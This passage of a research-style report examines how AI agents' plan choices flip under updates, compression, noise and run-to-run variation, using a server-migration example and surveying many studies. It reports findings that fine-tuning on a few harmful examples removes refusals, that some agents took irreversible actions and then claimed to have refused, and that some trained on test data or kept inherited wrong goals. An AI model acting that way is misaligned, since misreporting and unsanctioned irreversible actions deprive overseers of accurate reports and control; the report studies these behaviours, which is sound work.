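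Helcig and colleagues also compared two ways of rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits. One centres its grid of permitted values on zero, and the other fits the grid to the weights' range. The zero-centred grid flipped more tokens, up to three times as many where the original model was most confident. On a test where each answer is a single token, it kept 82.5% of the original accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the fitted grid. An agent's choice between two plans may be more like that test than like a long answer, where a flipped token can change the wording without changing the meaning.

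### Flips in the course of training

Felicio disturbed models that had already been trained, but training itself also flips choices. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn. DQN, one of the Atari-playing programs they studied, changed its preferred action in about 10% of situations with each update. Since DQN makes about ten million updates, its preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times during training.

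Other kinds of learning churn far less. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, it changed its answer for the average image about ten times in all. Classic planning methods that store a separate value for every situation in a small game changed each choice about once. In the Atari programs, the churn continued even when Schaul and colleagues gave the network fixed targets to learn, so the moving targets normally used in this kind of training don't explain it.

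Churn was useful in these games because a program whose preferences keep changing tries many different actions. DQN often learned well after Schaul and colleagues turned off its deliberate random moves. When they also made it act on an older, rarely updated copy of its network, its performance often collapsed. A version trained to keep wider margins, which churned less, still learned without random moves.

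The 10% figure doesn't carry over to language models, but churn is still a reason to run a second control. The investigator can start again from the old version and train it with the same method and number of steps, using examples that have nothing to do with speed or caution. If this placebo update also switches the agent to Plan B, training of any kind may be enough to flip the decision.

### What compression does to agents

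Tests on agents are closer to the hosting task, though they measure performance more than choices between plans. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) compressed 15 models and tested them on 12 kinds of agent task in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered performance by 1% to 3% on writing workflows and calling tools, and by 10% to 15% on what they call real-world applications, which include simulated science experiments, text-based games and tasks that require several tool calls.

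The larger loss on interactive tasks could be because small early changes alter everything that follows, or because those tasks are harder. Dong and colleagues found that compression disturbed the order of a model's top three tokens more than the order of its top ten. This fits the first explanation, but a comparison of token rankings doesn't identify the decision at which an agent's run went wrong.

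The type of compression also matters. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, gave models a fictional written procedure with ten ordered steps and one conditional step, along with a second procedure as a distraction. They asked for the exact steps of the first procedure and counted the steps that the model had made up or copied from elsewhere.

The experiment compared two kinds of compression. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, which scatters the errors. Low-rank compression stores each large table of weights as a product of smaller tables, which gives the errors a shared pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 29%. The low-rank copy added 1.3 more wrong steps per request than the original model, and the pruned copy added 0.07 more.

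Low-rank compression raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by only 7%, within the 15% limit that Kennedy and Kennedy describe as standard for accepting a compressed model. The compressed model still added 1.7 more wrong steps per request than the original. In Qwen3-8B, the increase was much smaller, at 0.2. All three models are small, and they only had to list the steps, so the experiment doesn't show how they would carry out a real procedure.

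This kind of damage could easily look like a change in values. Suppose the hosting agent's files also contain a procedure for closing down a test server, which begins with cancelling the contract. A damaged agent might copy that step into Plan A and cancel the contract on day one. It would seem to have started favouring speed, when it had only mixed up two procedures.

Felicio found that compression methods produce about as many flips as random noise of the same size. That finding and these results can both hold, because Felicio counted flips, while Kennedy and Kennedy looked for one particular kind of error. Patterned damage can change about as many tokens as random noise does and still push the agent repeatedly towards the same mistake. A random-noise control may miss this, and fine-tuning often uses low-rank changes too, so the better control for a fine-tuned agent is a placebo update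 made with the same low-rank method as the real update.

### Tasks gained and lost between checkpoints

An update can improve an agent's average score and still make it fail tasks it used to complete. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fill in web forms and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each round. They ran every checkpoint three times on the same 150 tasks, with one model simulating the web pages and another judging the results. Over the first three rounds, the completion rate rose from 74.9% to 79.3%.

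In each of those rounds, the agent did better on 23 to 28 tasks and worse on 19 to 21. Its results therefore changed on more than 40 tasks, although the average rose only slightly. Hashmi and colleagues also read some of the trajectories and found that the agent's actions had changed. On one task, for example, it began to choose the correct dispatch option after the first round.

Some of these changes are probably chance, since each task was run only three times and the analysis doesn't compare an unchanged checkpoint with itself. The original model completed 95 tasks in all three runs and 22 in none, which leaves 33 with mixed results. If every run of those 33 tasks had a 50% chance of success, two identical agents would differ on about 23 of them, roughly half the number of changes between checkpoints. The rest may reflect the training, but these counts can't link a lost task to a particular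 decision, let alone to a shift in values.

### Refusals that survive random noise

There is good evidence that some important decisions don't flip easily. Peng and colleagues tested four open chat models of seven to eight billion parameters on 80 harmful requests. They added noise to the weights in random directions, scaled it to the size of each layer, and increased it in steps. The models kept refusing near the original weights, a region the paper calls a safety basin. Past a certain amount of noise, refusals collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently. Their general knowledge, by contrast, declined gradually as the noise increased.

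Inside the basin, random changes to the weights barely affect whether the model refuses. This counts against the idea that any small change to a model can disrupt its values. It also makes an openly harmful request a useful reference case for the noise control, because the noisy copies should still refuse it if the noise is mild.

Directed weight changes, such as fine-tuning, can flip the decision to refuse. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on just 10 harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests that it didn't refuse rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. After training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the model stayed in the basin and almost always refused.

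*AsFT* (2025) later found that the basin is much wider in one direction than in others. A model could move a long way along the line between its versions before and after safety training and stay safe, but only a short way in harmful directions at right angles to that line. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning gave Qwen 2.5 7B a wider basin, and the model's refusals weakened more slowly as the noise grew. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the basin's edge as sharp and warns that one large update can cross it where many small ones might not.

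A plan choice like the one in the hosting example is probably much less stable than a refusal. Safety training teaches models to refuse openly harmful requests, so the margin for those refusals is likely to be wide. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, may produce near-ties. Peng and colleagues found that small amounts of noise could make a model refuse jailbreaks that had worked on the original. Their Llama-2 test is weak evidence because it used only six jailbreaks, four of which worked on the original model, but the result fits the view that near-ties flip easily.

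The instructions also affect stability. On Peng and colleagues' scale, where 100 is the most stable, the first version of Mistral-7B-instruct scored 74 with its default instructions and 21 without them. So an investigator who removes the hosting agent's usual instructions to simplify the test may make the agent's decisions look more fragile than they are.

### Measurements that would tie the flip to a value shift

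Even if the update flips the decision and neither noise nor a placebo update does, the cause may be narrower than a shift in values. The agent may have learned to avoid emailing service owners, for instance, or come to believe that moving everything at once is safe. The investigator has to look at many decisions to tell these explanations apart.

We can predict which decisions a value shift will flip. In the scorecard model, an update that moves the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 flips only the decisions with tipping points between those values, all towards the faster plan. By contrast, noise flips near-ties in both directions, and a new dislike of emailing owners affects only plans that involve emailing them.

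The investigator could write 80 decisions that trade speed against caution in different settings, such as repairing a database, ordering supplies or publishing a report. For each one, they would make delay steadily worse and record the point at which the old version switched plans. They would then use 40 of the decisions to estimate how far the update shifted the agent towards speed, and use that estimate to predict which of the other 40 should flip. If the predictions fail, the agent may have no single weight on speed that applies across settings, and "value shift" would be the wrong description.

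The direction of the changes is informative even where no plan flips. Suppose the updated version becomes more likely to choose the faster plan in 30 of the 40 test decisions. One random change to the weights could push many similar decisions the same way, so the shifts can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would give 30 or more shifts towards speed about once in 900 trials. The fair comparison is how often a single noisy copy or placebo update shifts at least 30 decisions towards speed.

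To tell whether the update changed the agent's priorities or its beliefs about risk, the investigator can state the risks in the history, for example that moving everything at once has a 10% chance of taking payroll offline for a day. They should also ask each version to repeat the figure, to check that neither ignored it. If the updated version accepts the same risk estimates as the old one but still chooses speed more often, a change in priorities is the better explanation.

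The test should also include decisions where speed and caution play no part, such as which of two equally good file formats to use. If the update flips as many of these as of the others, it has probably disturbed the agent's decisions in general. This part of the test needs no access to the model weights, so a company that rents its agent through another firm's interface can run it as long as both versions remain available.

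## Separating the flip from ordinary variation between runs

The comparison of 12 Plan B runs with 88 used 100 runs of each version. Most inquiries start with only one trajectory from before the update and one from after it, which isn't enough to show that anything changed. If an agent picks Plan B in 12% of its runs both before and after an update, there is about an 11% chance that one old run will pick Plan A and one new run will pick Plan B. If it picks Plan B in half its runs, the chance is 25%.

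People also tend to investigate the tasks where the two runs looked different and ignore the ones where they matched. If a company checks 50 tasks, and the agent's chance of choosing Plan B stays at 12% on each, the company should expect about five apparent switches to Plan B. To judge any of them, an investigator has to know the baseline variation, or how much repeated runs of one unchanged agent differ on the same task.

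### 60,000 runs of unchanged coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured ordinary variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. An agent solves a problem if its fix passes automated tests. The researchers ran all 12 combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 problems, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

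Across repeated runs, the best and worst scores for the same combination of model and harness differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a team that ran it twice could have reported a five-point improvement without changing anything.

Averaging these scores over 500 problems hides most of the variation on any single problem. The model DeepSWE-preview, also in R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the problems the five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. The hosting task is a single task, so its results vary more like those on one of these problems than like the benchmark scores, which differ by only a few points.

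Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always take its top token, didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B's scores in R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and the standard deviation didn't fall for any combination of model and harness. The setting can also change how well an agent performs. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. An investigator who tests at temperature 0 to reduce variation may be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one the company uses.

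### The first difference is rarely the decision

Two runs of the same agent usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median first difference was at token 5 with the recommended temperature and token 56 with temperature 0.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change how part of the Django web framework steps through pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to "search for" the relevant class, and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run searched one file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

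Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascades into a different strategy. They may be right, but they didn't swap the words at token 94 and rerun the agent, so the different search commands, or something later, may have mattered more.

Early differences usually can't be decisive, because they appear in nearly every pair of runs, including pairs that end the same way. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, would solve 49.1% of the problems in all five attempts, even though its runs also diverged early. In the hosting task, one run might begin with "I'll list the services" and another with "First, I need a list of services", and both might then write to the payroll team. If their plans diverge at all, they may do so thousands of tokens later.

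### How rounding reverses a near-tie

At temperature 0, the remaining variation comes partly from the environment and partly from arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server that runs a language model usually processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens.

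*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared requests processed in batches with a reference calculation that doesn't depend on batch size. Across five open models and three sets of maths and programming problems, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each text. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the rate was 0.48%. At that rate, if flips were independent, about 91% of 500-token passages would contain at least one.

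Most of the flips were swaps between leading candidates. In four of the models, the reference token was among the top two in 94% to 99% of cases and always among the top three. In the fifth, a version of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning, it was among the top two in only 70% of cases.

The values that each model stored about the text so far stayed about equally close to the reference until the first changed token, and then the gap grew at least twelvefold, so rounding errors weren't building up before the flip. When Chu and colleagues corrected only the changed tokens and the values stored at those positions, the rest of the text matched the reference again. The four models they tested this way needed an average of 0.93 to 2.35 corrections per text. A single flipped token can therefore account for every later difference between two texts, though those differences don't necessarily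 change the meaning.

An investigator who controls the servers can switch to calculations whose results don't depend on the batch. Each version then gives the same answer every time at temperature 0, if the environment's replies are also identical. But if the decision is nearly tied, the agent could easily have given the other answer, so the investigator still has to measure how often it gives each one under normal conditions.

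### Consistency in actions, tools and arguments

Comparing runs by their actions removes most differences in wording, but the actions also vary between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agents could search, open an article or give an answer. Each model tried each question ten times at temperature 0.7. The ten runs contained an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

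The models differed widely in how early their runs diverged. By the second step, Llama 3.1 70B had taken different actions across runs on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These are all older models, but the differences among them are a reason to measure the baseline on the agent being studied instead of using another agent's figure.

In a smaller test at temperature 0, with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro each took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of a question. This is compatible with the coding results because the question-answering runs lasted only about five steps and offered three possible actions, so there were far fewer chances to diverge.

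Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they used at most two different sequences of actions across runs, and 41% to 65% when they used four or more. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap. Agreement at the second step alone predicted correctness little better than chance, so an early split in actions is weak evidence that the outcome will change.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the choice of tools separately from their arguments, which are the details given to a tool, such as the recipient of an email. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

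In this experiment, 60% of first differences between runs came in the first two steps. The runs were short, though, averaging about two tool calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so the figure doesn't show that runs of a two-week task would usually diverge on the first day.

When a model used the tools in a consistent order on a task, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% on the other tasks. Consistency in the arguments didn't predict success. Yagubyan therefore treats differences in arguments as harmless, which was reasonable for variations such as "Alice" and "alice" but would be a mistake in the hosting task. There, an agent on Plan A and an agent on Plan B may both begin with the email tool, one to write to the payroll team and the other to give notice to the old host. The sequence of tools is the same, and the plans differ only in the arguments.

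### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that one token can redirect a whole text. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome.

To find such tokens, they had GPT-3.5 answer a question. At each position in the answer, they substituted each alternative token that the model had given a probability of at least 5%. The model wrote 30 new continuations from each substitution, and a second model extracted their final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

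For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token. At that point the model began to write "Mia Sara", and almost all later continuations ended with that wrong answer. Some forks were less obvious. In one maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% in a simple coin-flipping puzzle to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. They studied only one model, which is now old. Their method used about a million tokens per answer, so applying it to every token of a two-week agent run would be impractical.

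Later researchers tried to find forks using less compute. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the name "forking tokens" for the fifth of tokens where a model is most uncertain about what comes next.

 

Uncertainty is easy to measure, but a model can be uncertain between two words that lead to the same result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and tests candidate tokens by substituting them and letting the model continue. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of highly uncertain tokens have a role in planning, and many of the others only vary the phrasing or the calculation.

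*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83% of its forking points on a set of competition maths problems came during or just after a key reasoning step. That figure counts points in the middle of an equation, so it isn't evidence that most forks are choices between plans.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) comes closer to the effect of an update because it changes something inside the model. Weakening a signal inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours common words flipped one token in each of three arithmetic problems, and the model then reached the right answer. In one problem, it wrote "invited" instead of a comma and went on to count the birthday host, whom it had previously left out. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim to prove that the token caused the change.

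### How far small differences can spread

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, prove a limit on how far two versions' trajectories can diverge, whether through one flipped decision or many small differences. Let ε_t be the largest total variation between the two versions' choices of action at step t, across all histories that both could reach. If both versions start from the same point in the same environment, the probabilities of their trajectories differ in total variation by at most

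1 − (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_K), or 1 − ∏(1 − ε_t),

where K is the number of steps.

The proof pairs runs of the two versions, linking their random draws so that they choose the same action as often as possible. At step t, if their histories still match, they agree with probability at least 1 − ε_t. While they agree, the environment can give both the same reply, so their histories stay identical. Multiplying these probabilities gives the minimum chance that the two runs match to the end. Only runs that diverge can produce different outcomes, so the probability of any outcome can differ between the versions by at most one minus that product.

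If the versions differ by 1% at each of 100 steps, the limit is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they differ only at one early decision, where the chance of choosing Plan B moves from 12% to 88%, the limit is 76%.

These are upper limits, and the real effect may be much smaller because many different actions lead to the same result. The limits can still help rule out an explanation. For example, differences of 0.1% at each of 100 steps could change an outcome's frequency by at most 9.5 percentage points, so they couldn't explain a rise of 50 points. But nobody can check every history both versions might reach, and a sample may miss the history where the versions differ most.

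Wang, Luo and colleagues also edited agents' past reasoning during 80 tasks and found that the size of the edit didn't predict its effect. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced the total text the model read by 60.5%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. They think this happened because small edits can change the agent's later actions. But the agent ran at temperature 1, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the irregularity.

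### Why outcomes can't reveal the pattern

Suppose the old version never moves a service without asking its owner, and the updated version does so at least once in 63% of runs. The update may have made the agent choose Plan B on day one in 63% of runs. Or the agent may still start on Plan A every time but have a 1% chance of skipping a consultation at each of 100 steps. Both patterns produce the same 63%, so repeating the count over another thousand runs would make the figure more precise without showing which pattern produced it.

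Investigators can tell an early flip from ordinary variation by when each run first skips a consultation. If a single early decision is responsible, every affected run departs from Plan A on day one. If there is a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the first lapses are spread across the task, and only half of the affected runs have had one by about step 38. Investigators therefore need to record when each run first departs from the plan as well as how it ends. Replaying runs with the first choice changed is a more direct test.

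### Labelling the plans

To count how many runs follow each plan, the investigator needs a rule for classifying runs, and should write it before reading the new ones. The rule should be based on the agent's actions, because an agent can describe a cautious plan and then cancel the contract.

| Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Plan A | Asks a service's owner and waits for a reply before moving that service |
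| Plan B | Gives notice to the old host before any owner has replied |
| Other | Commits to a different approach, such as moving services in batches |
| Undecided | Only reads files or drafts messages without sending them |

*SWE-Trail* (2026) gives instructions for comparing a successful and a failed run of a coding agent. The labeller looks for the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome, ignoring changes in wording, harmless reordering and different ways of reading the same information. A difference counts if it changes, for example, the agent's working theory, the kind of edit it makes or how it checks its work. The labeller may also conclude that there is no meaningful difference.

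A second check in *SWE-Trail* hides which run succeeded and shows only the history before the split and each run's next action. An investigator should likewise hide which version produced each run, because a labeller who expects the new version to be reckless may read an ambiguous email as Plan B. Two people, or two models, should label the same sample so the investigator can see how often they disagree.

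Labelling errors shrink the measured difference between two rates. If the labeller confuses Plans A and B 10% of the time, true rates of 12% and 88% will appear as about 20% and 80%. A difference that large is still easy to see, but the same errors can hide a small one.

### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of runs per version:

n = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

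Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. On the coding benchmark, where σ was typically 1.5 percentage points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. Each run covers 500 problems, so each agent needs about 4,500 trajectories.

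A choice between two plans varies far more from run to run than a benchmark average does. If the agent picks Plan B with probability p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), so σ is about 50 percentage points when p is near one half. When the two versions pick Plan B at different rates, the investigator uses the average of their variances.

| Chance of Plan B, old version | Chance of Plan B, updated version | Runs needed per version |
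|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | 8 |
| 12% | 50% | about 20 |
| 12% | 25% | about 140 |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | about 1,570 |

For the first row, the formula gives only three runs per version, which is too few to trust. If three of the six runs follow Plan B, chance alone would put all three in the same version one time in ten. For this row, the table instead uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. With eight runs per version, this test has an 88% chance of detecting the change. In the second and third rows, it would require somewhat more runs than the formula gives.

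The last row is the softmax example at temperature 1, where the same small value shift barely changes the agent's choices. If the labeller is wrong 10% of the time, the number of runs needed rises from about 1,570 to about 2,450. For changes this small, comparing the log-probabilities of the two plans takes less compute than repeated runs. Such changes can still matter to a firm whose agent serves many customers, because a rise of 5 percentage points means 50 more Plan B runs in every 1,000.

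The investigator can estimate the rates from about ten runs per version, then use those estimates to set the sample size for a fresh set of runs. They shouldn't stop collecting runs as soon as the difference looks significant, because repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. They should also exclude the two trajectories that prompted the inquiry, since someone chose them for being different.

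The runs also have to be independent. The investigator should restore the files, mailboxes and contract records before each run, or a cancellation in one run may affect the next. To check the test, the investigator can split the old version's runs at random into two groups and compare them as if they came from different versions. If such splits often produce a significant difference, something is wrong with the test.

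Runs that start from the saved history measure only the decision. Other runs should start from the beginning of the task, because the updated version may ask different questions on the first morning and rarely reach the point where the old version had to choose.

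## Checking whether the agent stays with its first choice

The updated agent picks Plan B far more often than the old one on day one, but the effect on the whole task depends on whether it stays with that plan. Suppose 88% of the updated version's runs and 12% of the old version's start on Plan B, and every day a fifth of the runs still on Plan B switch to Plan A for good. After five days, 29% of the updated runs and 4% of the old ones are still on Plan B, so the gap shrinks from 76 percentage points to 25. If no runs switch, the gap stays at 76 points.

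### Four causes of commitment

An agent may stay on Plan B because of one or more of four causes. The investigator can tell them apart by removing one at a time in a simulated copy of the task and checking whether the agent returns to Plan A.

| Cause | In the hosting example | What to change in the simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| An action can't be undone | The agent has cancelled the contract, and the old host has given the machines to another customer | Let the agent withdraw the cancellation at no cost |
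| The other option has expired | Consulting every team takes eight days, and seven remain | Extend the deadline |
| The agent reads its own earlier text | Its notes from the first three days all treat Plan B as settled | Replace the notes with a neutral summary of the facts |
| The agent doesn't reconsider | The old host would reinstate the contract, but the agent never weighs the two plans again | Ask it to compare the plans, then tell it to switch |

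### When going back is costly or too late

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them, and the hosting task has an example of each. Reading the list of servers changes nothing. Pointing a web address at the new host can be reversed exactly. After cancelling the contract, the agent may be able to sign a new one at a higher price, which compensates for the cancellation without undoing it. If the agent deletes the only backup of the payroll database, nothing makes up for the loss. Once an agent has cancelled or deleted something, a better model or better instructions can't undo the damage.

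Such costs can keep even a perfectly rational agent on Plan B. Suppose that after the cancellation, going back to Plan A lowers its total by 2 points, from 8 − 4w to 6 − 4w. Plan B's total is still 3 + 6w, so the tipping point moves from w = 0.5 to w = 0.3. An agent at w = 0.49 would have preferred Plan A by 0.10 points on day one, but it now prefers Plan B by 1.90. If a company reinstalls the old version on day three, that version may therefore carry on with Plan B too.

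Some actions are reversible only for a while. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, scores how far an agent can undo a series of actions. An action with a time limit or similar condition counts as reversible while the condition holds and scores zero afterwards. For example, if the old host accepts withdrawals within 72 hours, an agent that changes its mind can go back on day two but not on day five.

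Revising a decision in an agent's context, the text the model reads before each step, doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, as *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. If an agent sent the cancellation on day one, a day-two message promising to wait for the teams' replies therefore doesn't count as a return to Plan A.

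### The pull of earlier text

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents continue a wrong course they find in their context. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from outsiders urged it to protect the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, departed from its instructions under this pressure, while newer models followed theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps.

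The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, although both had resisted the same pressure in their own runs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

In a harder version, the instructions were to cut emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after the change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to full compliance within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they had inherited. A hosting agent could similarly consult the remaining teams but leave the cancellation in place.

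The agents could have sold those shares, so irreversibility doesn't explain why they kept them. Unclear instructions were sometimes part of the reason. In the simpler test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal fully only when the instructions spelled out that the budget included shares it already held.

Inherited text had less effect in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients. Most models recovered, possibly because ranking patients is simpler than managing a fund. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied so much that an investigator has to test the specific agent under investigation.

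A record of failed work may make an agent more likely to stay with its first choice. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison in which agents switched strategy 63.5 percentage points less often when their history contained unsuccessful searches than when it was neutral but similar in length and structure. Many trials ended before the agent reached a search that the experimenters hadn't rigged, which may account for some of the drop. A Qwen model switched about 8 points less often when the failed work was described as someone else's, which counts against the idea that the model was attached to its own work.

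### 1,338 runs of agents that train other models

The most direct evidence on whether agents fail to reconsider their first choice comes from agents that train language models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 runs in which an agent had 10 hours and one graphics processor to improve a base model's score on a test. They defined a strategy as a training algorithm, a source of data and a sequence of training stages, and classed fixing bugs, reformatting data and adjusting settings as execution.

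The opening strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with full fine-tuning on example answers, which adjusts all of the model's weights. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, usually began by training only a small set of added weights. This difference held in all 28 combinations of seven tests and four base models. The percentages below cover only the runs where the researchers could identify the opening strategy.

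| Agent | Most common opening strategy | Later changes of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 transitions (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | Training added weights (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |
| All three | | 74 of 3,557 (2.1%) |

Even on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems where final scores were close to zero, no agent changed strategy from one training run to the next more than 10.6% of the time.

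The 2.1% rate may be slightly low. The researchers could follow the source of data across only 1,401 transitions, and 38 of those (2.7%) changed it. Even a small rate per transition adds up over a long task. If transitions were independent, a 2.1% rate would mean that about 24% of runs with 13 transitions changed strategy at least once. The actual changes were more concentrated, with all 35 changes of algorithm coming from 16 trajectories.

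#### Advice the agent ignored

Lim and colleagues then tried to help Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, revise its strategy. They gave it a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its results. Its average score on three tests rose from 33% to 49%, but it still kept to its strategy. In one run of each test, it adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

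On the programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and trained 14 variants of its original approach instead.

The 21 rejected suggestions are not independent, because the researchers counted advice again each time the evaluator repeated it. But the evaluator and the agent ran on the same model. That model could evidently recommend a new strategy when reviewing the work, so an inability to generate alternatives doesn't explain why the agent never tried one.

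Human advice before training changed which strategy the agent stuck with. On the competition maths test, a reviewer persuaded it to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent kept to that plan even when later training runs mostly scored zero.

#### One instruction to switch

For each of the three tests, Lim and colleagues returned to a saved point in one completed run and gave the agent a new instruction, with as much time left as it had at that point in the original run. In one branch, they asked it to reconsider its strategy. In another, they told it to switch to a named alternative that included reinforcement learning.

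| | School maths | Programming | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run continues | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The agent kept its fine-tuning approach every time it was asked to reconsider. Telling it to switch raised the school maths score by 17.44 points. The two maths scores in the middle row are only roughly comparable with the others because they come from a smaller or stricter test.

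The gain of 17.44 points compares one branch with one continuation, and the researchers chose both the alternative and the switching point after the original run had finished. That run had also gone badly. Other runs with the same journal, library and evaluator averaged 77.3% on school maths, compared with the 65.20% that the agent reached after switching. Still, the experiment shows that the agent could carry out a different strategy from that point and get a better result.

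The agent also had limited time left to switch. On competition maths, the new training took about 3.5 hours of the remaining 4 hours and 56 minutes. If the agent had started an hour and a half later, it couldn't have finished the same training.

Lim and colleagues' results support the idea that an agent whose opening strategy changed might well keep to the new one, but they don't show that a small value shift can produce a lasting change of plan. Claude Code and Codex CLI differ in their models, instructions and tools, and the team didn't slightly alter one agent's values to see whether its default changed. Their own experiments used Opus 4.6 because newer models gave less stable results or trained on test data, so the newest agents may behave differently.

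Coding agents behave similarly. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), whether an agent reads the code first or starts editing is visible within 10 steps and correlates with success. Agents kept the same approach regardless of how complex the task was.

### Short-sighted first steps

An agent may choose a plan because its first step looks good, before the plan's problems appear. In the hosting task, the agent can report a cancelled contract on day one, but the payroll team's objections may arrive a week later.

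Wang and colleagues, who found that a forced first step could decide the result, also measured what agents did when free to choose that step. An agent that judged one step at a time chose the trap first in 55.6% of cases and recovered from its first error only 5.4% of the time. Keeping several candidate paths open raised recovery to 11.4%, but the agent also chose the trap first more often (71.9%). Simulating a few steps ahead cut trap choices to 23.6% and raised recovery to 22.4%. Even an agent using a fuller planning method, which revised its estimates of earlier steps based on simulated outcomes, recovered from only 29.7% of first errors.

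They also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. For any two actions with different immediate scores, there is a possible task in which the higher-scoring action leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of any chosen size. Considering more paths doesn't remove the problem, because a task can have enough high-scoring dead ends to exclude the best path at the first step. This is a worst-case proof, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

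A short-sighted agent could choose Plan B with no change in how much it values speed. The test for changed beliefs, which states the risks in the saved history, can also reveal short-sightedness.

### Settling early is not the same as settling too soon

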